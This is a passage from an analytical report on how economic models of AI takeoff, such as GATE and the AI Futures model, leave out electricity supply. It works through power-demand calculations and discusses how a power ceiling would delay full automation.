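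*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds a case in which total compute, Q, approaches a finite maximum. People can then keep some jobs permanently, because automating those jobs is possible but would use too much of the limited compute. A lasting limit on power supply would have much the same effect.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, predicts when AI will automate AI research and how quickly superintelligence will follow. Its model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), focuses on a leading AI developer. The forecasters prepare time series of that developer's compute and staff in advance and use them as inputs. The model does not cover chip production or the automation of the wider economy.

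Those series may already account for energy limits. The forecasters say that growth in compute could soon slow as developers run into limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. When they lowered their series for compute and staff, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder moved about a year later. They do not say how much of the revision, if any, reflects energy. To avoid counting energy limits twice, anyone adding a power ceiling should first work out how much power the projected compute would need, and lower the series only where that exceeds the likely supply.

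The group's earlier *Compute Forecast*, written for AI 2027, shows how such a path can come about. It multiplied a 1.35-fold annual improvement in chips by a 1.65-fold annual increase in production to project that the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s to 100 million by the end of 2027. It also lists power demand, which rises from 5 gigawatts in 2023 to 62 gigawatts in 2027. That average increase of 88% a year is far above the 13% implied by Davidson's early build-out. The power figures follow from the chip forecast, so readers have to judge for themselves whether utilities could deliver that much power.

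How much a power shortage would matter depends on how takeoff happens. The key uncertainty is whether, once AI has fully automated AI research, better research judgement alone can make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. It can in 38% of the simulations. With the forecasters' median settings, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only judgement improved. Takeoff then relies more on additional compute, and in some runs it stalls until more compute arrives. A power shortage would do the most damage in those runs.

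*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines how slower compute growth affects the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

### Models from 2026

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that models of an economy run by AI agents must separate compute, which provides processing capacity, from energy, which allows it to operate continuously. Among recent models of AI and growth, this comes closest to including energy in the production function. However, the paper takes its figures for electricity demand from the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose base case has data-centre demand growing 2.28-fold between 2024 and 2030, or 14.7% a year. Because that projection comes from outside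 the model, it cannot show how much electricity an economy would need during a takeoff.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) models energy supply from renewable and non-renewable sources, but it takes the growth of AI demand as given and leaves out the rest of industry. An energy shortage therefore cannot reduce the investment that creates the demand. Energy-system models such as the one in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) do make AI compete with other users for electricity, but they are not takeoff models.

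*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI systems that improve their successors, lists labour, data and three kinds of compute (for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers) as possible bottlenecks. A power shortage would appear as a shortage of all three kinds of compute at once. The damage would depend on how well the developer could substitute other inputs, such as more capable models, for the missing compute.

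The table compares how the main models treat energy.

| Model | Source of compute growth | Electricity | Physical cap | What a user can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Investment chosen by a planner | No input | Distant limits on heat and hardware efficiency | Both limits |
| Davidson | Assumed spending growth, plus research and economic feedback | No input | Ceiling on hardware efficiency | Model parameters, in an online tool |
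| Korinek and Suh | Assumed growth in automation; saving builds capital | Power plants count as capital | Optional fixed factor | Pace of automation and weight of the fixed factor |
| Restrepo | Outside assumption | Sometimes bundled with compute | None | Path of Q |
| *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* | Outside assumption | Not separate from compute | Maximum Q in one case | Level of the maximum |
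| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Outside time series | Possibly reflected in the series | No separate cap | Model parameters, on a website |
| *The Agentic Economy* | Compute enters separately from energy | Explicit | Grid capacity and cooling named as constraints | Energy, independently of compute |

### Why modellers leave energy out

Modellers rarely defend the omission directly, so readers have to infer their reasons from how they justify other simplifications.

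The most obvious candidate is that electricity is cheap relative to chips. But a chip has no substitute for electricity, so once operators have exhausted any savings from more efficient use, a 10% shortfall idles about 10% of the chips. By standard reasoning, the shortfall would reduce computing by only about 0.5% if electricity makes up 5% of its cost, but that reasoning applies only to inputs that firms can partly replace with others.

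A better argument for leaving electricity out is that chips may be the tighter constraint. Korinek and Suh think chips and chip factories are the likely bottlenecks in the short term. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years to build, while a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. But the analysis associates power plants with investments of $10 billion to $30 billion by a single AI developer, and new chip factories with about $300 billion, so a developer could run short of power long before it needed a new factory. GATE's default investment is large enough for both constraints to apply.

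Tractability is another likely reason. It helps explain why GATE holds general productivity constant, and Korinek and Suh say that combining fixed factors with automated research was beyond the scope of their paper. For models with an outside compute path, this is a weak excuse, because a power limit takes one extra line:

usable compute = the smaller of (what the chips can perform) and (power available × operations per joule)

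GATE is harder to modify, because its planner would also need to track chip efficiency and decide how much generating capacity to build. But a single model can feasibly represent both chips and grids. Özgün, McConnell and colleagues at DNV, a Norwegian risk-management company, built one that includes semiconductor scaling and grid constraints, though it models data-centre growth rather than economic growth.

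Modellers now have reasonable figures for power demand. Epoch AI, for instance, finds that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months. Modellers know much less about how fast supply could grow if AI developers were willing to pay almost anything. But many parameters already in takeoff models rest on equally thin evidence, so the lack of data alone doesn't justify leaving supply out. The AI Futures forecasters call many of their parameters intuitive guesses, and Davidson used wartime munitions to estimate how fast chip spending could rise. Modellers could make a similar estimate for power stations.

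Some modellers may expect power supply to keep up. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that existing trends in compute, investment and energy can feasibly continue until 2030, and that a change in investor sentiment is a more credible cause of a slowdown. That supports leaving power out of a model that extends current trends for a few years, but it is a much weaker reason to leave power out of a model in which AI investment jumps to many times its current level. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that bottlenecks are already making the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, despite booming investment, although it finds more room for growth after 2030.

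Restrepo is optimistic about the longer term because AGI would itself help expand the energy supply. That may well be true once AI can design, approve and build power stations faster than people do. But developers first need electricity to train and run those systems, so the argument barely applies to the years before full automation, when a shortage would delay takeoff.

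## Converting a GATE path into electricity demand

GATE has no variable for electricity, but readers can use the model's output to calculate how much power a simulated path needs and check whether a real grid could supply it. The calculations below combine GATE's published inputs with current hardware figures and are not runs of the model.

### The formula

power = (physical operations per year ÷ 31.6 million) ÷ chip energy efficiency × overhead

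A year has 31.6 million seconds, so the two divisions give the watts that the chips draw. The overhead covers everything else in the building, such as ordinary processors, network switches, cooling and electrical losses. A training run is a fixed amount of work, so its energy can be calculated without knowing how long it takes:

energy = physical operations ÷ chip energy efficiency × overhead

Both formulas use physical operations, but GATE's automation equations use effective operations. Dividing effective operations by that year's software efficiency gives physical operations.

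Electricity use has to be calculated separately for chips of different ages, because better designs don't make installed chips more efficient. Suppose the world's stock of compute grows 2.6-fold a year, 30% of it wears out annually, and each year's new chips use 40% less energy per operation than the last. The stock then uses about a third more electricity per operation, on average, than the newest chips. The gap widens if purchases slow down.

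### Current figures

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies chip power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and the network, and by 1.14 to include cooling and other losses in a specialised AI facility, for a total of 1.45 kilowatts per H100. The examples below use 1.4 kilowatts, twice the chip's draw, or about 7 × 10^11 operations per joule for the whole facility. At GATE's starting price, a billion dollars' worth of chips needs 44 megawatts.

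A grid connection has to cover the facility at full load, so the overhead is higher. For servers built around Nvidia's newer GB200 chip, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for cooling and losses at peak. Together these multiply chip power by 2.44, which means the chips use about 40% of the total. For large operators such as Google and Amazon, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lowers the factor for cooling and losses to about 1.2.

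Newer chips draw more power but perform more operations per watt. A GB200 draws 1,200 watts, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog summary of SemiAnalysis data, reports that 8-bit operations per watt rose by 47% from the H100's generation to the GB200's, and by another 83% in the next generation, Rubin. Together these gains make Rubin about 2.7 times as efficient as the H100, an improvement of 28% a year over the roughly four years between them.

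The long-run trend in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) follows the best chips available at each date. For whole computing clusters, Epoch AI assumes a slower gain of 26% a year. The choice of rate makes little difference over two or three years, but over ten years 40% compounds to a 29-fold gain and 26% to a tenfold gain.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI capacity was 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It multiplied the rated power of chips sold by five large manufacturers by an overhead factor of 2.5 to get this figure. The chips would need 30 gigawatts if they all ran at full power at once, so average consumption is lower. Epoch AI also estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, which implies 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

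The newest global figure is less precise. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the total for mid-2026 at "tens of gigawatts" and says that data centres' power requirements have been roughly doubling every year. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* allows a more exact update, reporting that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If chips became 26% to 40% more efficient over that year, power needs grew 1.9- to 2.1-fold. At that pace, AI power capacity would reach 56 to 62 gigawatts at the end of 2026.

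For comparison, the world generates about 3,200 gigawatts of electricity on average. That follows from a Brookings estimate that data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity.

### Spending $25 trillion on chips

Suppose GATE's planner spent all of the $25 trillion that Potlogea and Ho report for 2025 on chips, at the starting price of 10^18 operations per year per dollar:

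$25 trillion × 10^18 = 2.5 × 10^31 operations per year

2.5 × 10^31 ÷ 31.6 million ≈ 7.9 × 10^23 operations per second

7.9 × 10^23 ÷ 10^15 ≈ 790 million H100s

790 million × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 1.1 terawatts

That is about a third of the world's average electricity output and more than twice that of the United States. GATE's implied price is about $32,000 per H100. SemiAnalysis estimates that a large buyer pays $250,000 for an H100 server with its storage and networking, or about $31,000 for each of its eight chips, so $32,000 is a reasonable price for everything except the building.

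Newer chips would increase the total. Epoch AI found that at the end of 2025, the GB200 gave 1.76 times as much computing per dollar as the H100. Its computing per watt was only about 1.47 times as high, so the same $25 trillion would need 20% more power, for a total of 1.3 terawatts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, faster than either estimate for energy efficiency, so each year a dollar spent on chips buys hardware that needs more power.

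However, GATE's planner does not pay list price, because the model's adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive. How much compute a given investment buys therefore depends on how much the world already has. *GATE* sets the starting stock at 10^28 operations a year. Published estimates were ten to thirty times as high, but the modellers reduced them because developers could not devote all of that capacity to AI training. On H100s, the starting stock would draw only 0.44 gigawatts.

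A $25 trillion budget multiplies this small starting stock 6.4-fold in a year but adds only 2.4 gigawatts of demand. The added chips have a list price of $54 billion, and adjustment costs absorb the other 99.8% of the budget. If the starting stock instead uses 30 gigawatts, which corresponds to about 6.8 × 10^29 operations a year, the same budget adds 47 gigawatts.

These two results were calculated as if the year were a single step, but the formula describes a continuous process in which every addition makes the next one cheaper. A continuous calculation that also subtracts the chips that wear out gives net additions of about 9 and 53 gigawatts. Demand stays far below 1.1 terawatts with either method.

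The larger starting stock is more realistic. *GATE* puts actual spending on compute at $200 billion a year at the start of the simulation, which the adjustment-cost formula converts into less than one gigawatt of new demand with the default stock. The real industry added about 15 gigawatts during 2025 if AI's power needs doubled that year, in line with the recent trend.

Even the higher first-year figure, 53 gigawatts, is less than twice the roughly 30 gigawatts that AI is likely to have added in 2026. A real grid could therefore conceivably support the first year of GATE's spending path, but only because the model's adjustment costs keep most of the money from becoming hardware. These costs only delay the demand for power. If the planner kept spending $25 trillion a year on H100-class chips, the total stock of chips would need roughly 300 to 500 gigawatts after five years, depending on where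 it started.

### Training a system that can do every task

If the finished system does as much extra inference on each task as GATE permits, the default training requirement for full automation falls from 10^36.5 to 10^34 effective operations. Dividing by software efficiency then gives the physical operations, and the energy follows at H100 efficiency:

- If software is 100 times better than in 2025, training takes 10^32 physical operations and about 39,000 terawatt-hours.
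- If software is 10,000 times better, training takes 10^30 physical operations and about 390 terawatt-hours.

The first figure is 1.4 times the world's annual electricity generation, so no one could do the training in a year on H100s. The second is slightly less than data centres used in 2024 and would average 44 gigawatts over a year.

Better chips also lower electricity demand, though less than better software does. Five years of 40% annual gains would cut both figures by a factor of 5.4, to about 7,200 and 72 terawatt-hours. Gains of 26% a year would cut them by a factor of only 3.2.

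Under GATE's default settings, the 10,000-fold case cannot be reached, because software efficiency approaches its ceiling ever more slowly and never gets there. Even a hundredfold gain takes considerable effort, because each advance makes the next one harder. Software efficiency starts growing at 70% a year, but by the time it has improved 100-fold, the original research budget of $5 billion a year produces growth of only about 8%. A budget a thousand times larger raises that to 21%.

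The energy estimates are too low partly because they ignore how much time real chips spend waiting for data. In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) put the useful output of large clusters at 45% to 55% of the theoretical maximum, and say that recovering from hardware failures adds about 30% to training time. Chips still use electricity while they wait, so the true energy use could be twice as high or more.

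GATE has no separate training runs. It adds each year's training compute to a running total, in which operations from earlier years count for less because software was worse then. Dividing the whole total by the final software efficiency ignores this difference. The error should be modest if training compute grows quickly, because the most recent years then make up most of the total.

Uncertainty about the training requirement itself is far larger. At the low end of GATE's permitted range, 10^33, with the same inference substitution and software 100 times better, training would take 12 terawatt-hours. At the high end, 10^41, training would still take 12 million terawatt-hours even with software 10,000 times better. That is over 400 years of the world's current electricity generation.

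### Running digital workers

A digital worker on the hardest task needs 10^24 effective operations a year. With the software of early 2025, that is 3.2 × 10^16 physical operations a second, or 32 H100s drawing 44 kilowatts. The table shows how the requirement changes as software improves, assuming H100-class chips throughout. The number of digital workers, 3.6 billion, matches the human labour force in GATE. Every row except the second assumes that developers have completed the full 10^36.5 operations of training.

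| Digital workers | 2025 software | 100 times better | 10,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, on the hardest task | 44 kW | 0.44 kW | 4.4 W |
| One, on the hardest task, if training stops at 10^34 | 4.4 GW | 44 MW | 0.44 MW |
| 3.6 billion, all on the hardest task | 160 TW | 1.6 TW | 16 GW |
| 3.6 billion, spread evenly over all tasks | 7.7 TW | 77 GW | 0.77 GW |

The even spread is the better guide to replacing today's workforce. The compute that a worker needs rises exponentially from the easiest task to the hardest, so the average is about a twentieth of the maximum. Even so, with 2025 software the digital workforce would need more than twice the world's electricity. With software 100 times better, it would need 77 gigawatts, not far above AI's likely capacity at the end of 2026. But GATE's fastest growth requires many more digital workers than there are people, and for a given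 level of software and chips, power use rises in proportion to the number of workers.

The second row of the table shows that the shortcut in the training example, stopping at 10^34, greatly reduces training but requires 100,000 times as much inference for each worker on the hardest task. The 390 terawatt-hours of training and the 4.4-watt worker therefore belong to different strategies, and combining them would be a mistake. Full training with software 10,000 times better takes about 123,000 terawatt-hours on H100s, more than four years of world electricity generation.

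The extra training saves energy overall once digital workers have done about 32 million worker-years on the hardest task. This break-even point doesn't depend on the quality of software or chips, because both affect training and inference equally. It is less than 1% of the work the human workforce does in a year, so further training would make sense in an economy where digital workers did hard tasks on a large scale.

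The figure of 10^24 is uncertain. The modellers based it loosely on the human brain, and GATE's settings allow values up to a hundred times higher or lower, which would put the first entry in the table anywhere from 0.44 kilowatts to 4.4 megawatts.

### Common errors

Most mistakes in this kind of conversion come from using a number that measures something slightly different from what the formula needs.

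- Treating effective compute as physical compute overstates power by the full gain in software, up to 10,000-fold in GATE. The opposite mistake is to count software progress twice. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, for example, advertises up to 50 times more inference per megawatt for the GB200's generation than for the H100's. That figure includes faster connections between chips and less precise arithmetic, so it can't replace operations per joule in the formula. The gain in 8-bit operations per watt was 47%.

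- Mixing numerical precisions can easily halve or double the answer. GATE's starting price assumes 10^15 operations a second for an H100, which is its 16-bit speed. The 8-bit speed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* is 1.979 × 10^15. Counts of "H100-equivalents" also use 8-bit operations, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. They measure computing rather than power, so a million H100-equivalents of newer chips draw less than a million H100s.

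- Using chip power in place of facility power understates demand by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Some published figures already include the overhead. Epoch's 30 gigawatts does, but the power figures in its chip sales data do not.

- Counting investment as installed hardware causes the largest error in the $25 trillion example, where the list-price calculation gives about 120 times as much new demand as GATE's own formula does with its default starting stock. Even chips that buyers have paid for may not be running yet. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation, on the assumption that installation takes one quarter.

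## Adding a ceiling on power supply

A power ceiling adds one restriction to a model like GATE. The chips that run in a given year cannot together draw more power than utilities and private generators deliver:

usable physical compute = the smaller of Q and (P × e × 31.6 million)

Q is the number of operations per year that the installed chips could perform, P is the power available to AI in watts, and e is the number of operations a whole facility performs per joule. P and e both change from year to year.

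GATE's heat limit, C_L, cannot represent a power shortage, because even its lowest setting is far too high. If every power station in the world powered only H100s, the chips could perform about 7 × 10^31 operations a year, less than a thousandth of that setting. A modeller therefore has to change GATE's code to add a realistic ceiling.

### Changing the model

The formula behind the heat limit is still a good starting point, because it reduces usable compute smoothly. GATE's solver improves its plan in small steps, and an abrupt cut-off could make it unreliable. But GATE's formula removes half of all compute when the stock of chips exactly matches the limit, whereas a real grid could supply all of those chips. A sharper version avoids most of this loss:

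usable compute = Q ÷ (1 + (W/P)^k)^(1/k)

W is the power that the installed chips would draw at full load. Setting k to 1 gives the same curve as GATE's heat limit. With k at 8, the economy loses only 8% of its compute when W equals P, and the curve is still smooth.

W needs its own equation, because chips of different ages use different amounts of power:

yearly change in W = (operations per second added ÷ operations per joule of new chips) − 0.3 × W

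A ceiling on power supply also changes how effective compute grows. GATE's usual growth equation adds new chips and subtracts worn-out ones, with depreciation of 30% a year. *GATE* notes that this equation no longer holds when compute approaches a cap. Software progress still applies in full, because it improves every operation that the available power allows.

The modeller would also have to correct GATE's starting stock of compute, which would draw only 0.44 gigawatts if it consisted of H100s. With that stock, a ceiling of 30 gigawatts would have no effect in the first year, even if the planner spent $25 trillion on chips. If the stock starts at 30 gigawatts, the same budget raises demand to about 83 gigawatts within a year, well above the ceiling even if it doubles to 60 gigawatts.

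Adjustment costs also need recalibrating. Under GATE's default formula, doubling a 30-gigawatt stock of H100s in one year costs roughly $10 trillion. The industry probably came close to doubling its capacity in 2026, when worldwide spending on data centres was almost $1 trillion. Adding a power ceiling while keeping the default costs would probably exaggerate how hard it is to expand capacity.

### How fast compute can grow

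When the ceiling binds, extra chips add nothing, and physical compute grows only as fast as power and chip efficiency together:

growth factor of compute = growth factor of power × growth factor of chip efficiency

If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, compute grows 2.8-fold a year when AI's power supply doubles annually and 1.68-fold when it grows by 20%. The rule uses the average efficiency of all running chips, but under steady growth that average improves at the same rate as the newest designs. GATE's hardware efficiency, H, does not appear in the rule because cheaper chips ease a power shortage only if they also use less energy.

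The following calculation, which again uses GATE's inputs but does not run the model, shows how this affects the date of full automation. With as much extra inference as GATE permits, full automation requires a training run of 10^34 effective operations. The largest run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25, so training must grow 200-million-fold, or by 8.3 powers of ten. Software can supply at most four of those powers of ten, so physical compute must supply at least 4.3.

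In GATE, software efficiency initially grows at 70% a year, compounded continuously, so it doubles in a year and adds 0.30 powers of ten annually. If AI's power supply also doubles every year, growth in physical compute adds another 0.45 a year, and the 8.3 powers of ten needed for full automation take about 11 years. If power grows by 20% a year, physical compute adds only 0.23 a year. Software then reaches its ceiling after 13 years, and full automation takes about 19.

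These figures rest on some generous simplifications. Most obviously, they assume software keeps doubling until it suddenly stops, whereas in GATE its progress slows from the start. The table corrects for this, first with software research spending fixed at $5 billion a year and then with a budget a thousand times larger.

| Growth of AI's power supply | Years to full automation, software doubling yearly up to its ceiling | AI power in that year | Years if software slows as in GATE | Years with a thousandfold research budget |
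|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 11 | 32 TW | 15 | 13 |
| Tenfold every five years | 13 | 5.4 TW | 19 | 17 |
| Doubles for five years, then grows 20% a year | 14 | 2.6 TW | 23 | 20 |
| 20% a year | 19 | 0.49 TW | 27 | 24 |

The power column is based on the assumption that AI used 15 gigawatts at the start of 2025. AI's power use cannot double every year for long enough to complete the example, because eleven doublings would bring it to 32 terawatts, ten times the world's electricity output and about twice humanity's total energy use. At 20% growth, AI would end up using about as much electricity as the United States generates today, which is far more plausible.

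The slower cases run into a limit on chip efficiency, which cannot keep improving by 40% a year indefinitely. Ho and colleagues estimate that the physical limit for 16-bit arithmetic is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, which chips would reach in 16 years at that rate. If progress stopped there, the 19 years in the last row would become 25, and the 27 years would become 44. If the power supply never grew, full automation would not arrive, because chip efficiency and software together could provide only 6.3 of the 8.3 powers of ten needed.

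A shortage that lowers the amount of power delays full automation much less than one that lowers its growth rate. If AI permanently had a third less power than in the first row, but its supply still doubled every year, full automation would arrive only three or four months later.

### How the planner would respond

Every row of the table assumes that the largest training run always gets the same share of the world's AI compute. That share is tiny, since the run that GATE starts with used less than 0.01% of the operations that 30 gigawatts of H100s could perform in a year. A planner facing a power ceiling could therefore move much more compute from inference to training.

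Suppose the planner devoted half of all AI power to training from the end of 2025, with software slowing as in GATE and a constant research budget. Counting from the start of 2025, the economy would reach 10^34 effective operations in about 13 years instead of 27 if power grew by 20% a year, and in about eight years instead of 15 if power doubled every year. In the 20% case, AI would be using around 270 gigawatts by then. Concentrating compute therefore saves more time here than faster growth in power does, though it would be much harder for competing firms than for a single planner. Real clusters get only about half of their chips' theoretical output, which would add as much as a year in either case.

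Using more power for training leaves less to run digital workers in the meantime, and therefore less output to invest. But even when AI can automate every task, there may not be enough power to do it. A system trained with only 10^34 effective operations needs so much inference that, with H100s and software 100 times better than in 2025, all the world's electricity could run only about 73,000 digital workers on the hardest task. Scarce power therefore strengthens the case for training beyond the minimum needed to automate every task.

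More software research would also help, but the returns in GATE diminish steeply. Doubling the research budget speeds up software progress by only about 10%, and the thousandfold increase in the table saves two to three years.

The planner would also want chips that perform more operations per joule, even if they cost more. Operators would replace old chips before they wore out, since retiring an inefficient chip frees power for a better one. GATE cannot represent these choices without another equation, because its hardware research improves only operations per dollar. One option is to let chip efficiency rise in proportion to H^1.2. At GATE's initial rate of hardware progress, efficiency would then grow about 40% a year. It would also need its own physical limit.

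Finally, the planner would build power stations. Whether this solves the problem depends mainly on how long they take.

### A ceiling that investment can raise

A fixed ceiling follows a path the modeller chooses, so money cannot change it. This is easy to add and useful for testing how much power matters, but over a decade or more it is unrealistic. The alternative is to let the planner buy generating capacity that arrives after a delay:

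yearly change in P = capacity ordered L years earlier − capacity retired

L is the number of years between ordering a power station and using its electricity. For the first L years of the simulation, orders placed before the start determine the ceiling, and the planner cannot raise it however much it spends. After that, power is another form of capital, and the planner can compare its return with that of chips or research.

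A temporary limit on power growth delays automation much less than a lasting one. In the simplest version of the worked example, suppose the power available to AI grows by 20% a year for four years, then doubles annually once new plants open. Full automation takes just over 12 years, about one year longer than if power had doubled annually from the start. If power kept growing at 20% a year, full automation would take 19 years.

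GATE's default planner would probably understate the harm from the delay, because it knows exactly how automation will unfold and would order power stations years before it needed them. Real investors are more cautious. In its work on lead times, Epoch AI argues that they would rather expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see the returns before going further. It cites Sam Altman's attempt in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, which investors and chipmakers met with disbelief. If each tenfold stage takes three years, capacity can grow by at most 115% a year; if it takes five, the limit is 58%, the rate in the table's second row. GATE's uncertainty add-on could capture some of this caution, since the planner would hesitate to order power stations for an automation boom that might stall.

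The right value of L varies by technology. Works in Progress reports that the median US power plant's wait for a grid connection has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. On-site generation can be much faster. Ostrovsky describes how xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Adding 30 gigawatts a year this way would require about 70 such projects to be under way at once, all competing for turbines. A good model would therefore include several sources of power, each with its own delay, cost and maximum rate of construction.

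### Studies of slower compute growth

Neither Epoch AI nor Davidson appears to have published a run of a takeoff model with a power ceiling. The closest substitutes are studies of how slower compute growth, whatever the cause, affects AI capabilities.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025, bases its slowdown on OpenAI's spending projections, in which the company's compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The researchers estimate that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the earlier trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the time before they are reached falls in the period of slow growth.

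The same method gives a rough estimate of a power ceiling's effect. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven months, while OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. If power doubled each year, compute would grow 2.8-fold a year and task length would double about every eight months. If power grew by 20% a year, task length would double about every 16 months. The eight-month and 16-month figures were calculated from the study's formula and do not appear in the study.

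To check the theory, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in each family share the same algorithms. Task length rose with training compute similarly in both families, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers do not consider this evidence decisive.

The study's most important assumption is that better algorithms come only from experiments, which also need compute. A power ceiling therefore slows hardware and software together. In GATE, software progress depends on research spending, so the planner can respond to a ceiling by paying for more research. If the study is right, GATE with a ceiling would still underestimate the delay. The assumption also rules out AI systems that speed up software research without much additional compute. If such systems are possible, power matters less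 than either approach implies, at least until software nears its limits.

### How much power will be available

A ceiling requires an estimate of how much power AI developers can get, but most published forecasts estimate how much they will want. Those demand forecasts have also risen quickly. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, projected that US AI capacity could grow from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, the report also expected a single leading training run to need over 4 gigawatts by then. Less than a year later, Ostrovsky's guide for Epoch put the figures at 100 gigawatts for US AI and 10 for a training run, if trends continue. Anthropic expected the US AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts as early as 2028.

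Morgan Stanley has made one of the few estimates of the shortfall. *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that the bank expects US data centres of all kinds to need 97 gigawatts by 2028, of which 70 gigawatts lack a supply. On-site gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear projects would reduce the gap to 33 gigawatts, which implies a ceiling of about 64 gigawatts, roughly a third below demand. The article also cites a June 2026 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which estimates that data centres could use up to 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, compared with about 4.4% in 2023. At today's level of generation, 11.8% is an average of nearly 60 gigawatts.

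Global forecasts are sometimes much lower. In one scenario described by Our World in Data, data centres use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, about half of it for AI. At today's level of generation, AI's share would average around 48 gigawatts, but AI data centres probably already have more capacity than that. Average use and capacity are not directly comparable, but a modeller who used this scenario as a ceiling would risk capping AI's power use below a level it has nearly reached.

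Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?" argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky's July 2026 guide makes a similar case and concludes that US supply will "probably" keep up. US generation has stayed flat for decades, but so has demand, and steady prices suggest that the country could have built more if customers had wanted it. Electricity is also cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually pay for gas turbines, solar panels or batteries.

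Another part of the argument is that the grid has spare capacity most of the time. Ostrovsky writes that the grid could free up 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. This is equivalent to a complete shutdown for about 22 hours a year, so they would lose very little compute. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a similar finding from a Duke University report, that US grids could connect roughly 100 gigawatts of data centres in the near term without new power plants or transmission upgrades. Ostrovsky acknowledges that data centres would already be cutting their use at peak times if it were easy.

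Developers can also divide a training run among several sites if no single location has enough power. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts, less than the 10 gigawatts a leading training run might need by 2030. In October 2025, Epoch AI outlined how a 10-gigawatt run could work across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, although it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

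The evidence on the other side is mostly about how long construction takes. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation. Transformer deliveries that once took 24 to 30 months now take four or five years, and the utility AEP Ohio paused all new data-centre connections. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, cites a Goldman Sachs warning that the US grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck. 刘 reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that each quarter's delay to a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $10 billion in revenue.

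Companies are paying to avoid the grid, much as Epoch predicted. SemiAnalysis reports that Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site power in the first part of 2026, and that Google plans 930 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines at one campus. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., June 2026) predicted that on-site power would supply at least half of the data-centre capacity added each year by 2028. But on-site power is also constrained. 刘 describes a shortage of gas generators so severe that companies are converting old aircraft engines, and a large Oracle project in New Mexico that may miss its 2028 opening because regulators blocked a gas pipeline.

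For the next few years, Epoch's view seems more accurate, at least if AI investment follows its current trend. Companies are finding ways around many of the delays, and even a shortfall as large as Morgan Stanley's would cause a delay of only months in the worked example if supply kept growing quickly. The longer term looks harder. Horton (2026), who spent eight years in the UK government's energy department, points out in *AI is going to run out of power* that growing from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030 implies 500 by 2035 at the same pace. That would take more electricity each year than all US customers now buy. Spare grid capacity and converted aircraft engines cannot supply that much, so growth would depend on power plants and transmission lines that developers would have to start building well before 2035.

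A reasonable central case for GATE would therefore let AI's power supply grow by 60% to 80% a year until 2030 and more slowly afterwards, unless the planner pays for new plants in time. GATE's default investment would still reach that ceiling in its first year.

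## Adding the price of electricity

A power ceiling leaves chips idle however much their owners would pay to run them. When supply keeps up with demand, electricity is an ordinary running cost, and its price affects how much compute a budget can provide. The cost of having a chip for a year is:

annual cost of compute = chip price × (depreciation + return on capital) + power × hours per year × electricity price

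GATE accounts for depreciation and the cost of capital, but it has no electricity term. Its stock of compute shrinks by 30% a year, and the planner's 5% discount rate makes it costly to tie up money in chips.

### What one chip costs to run

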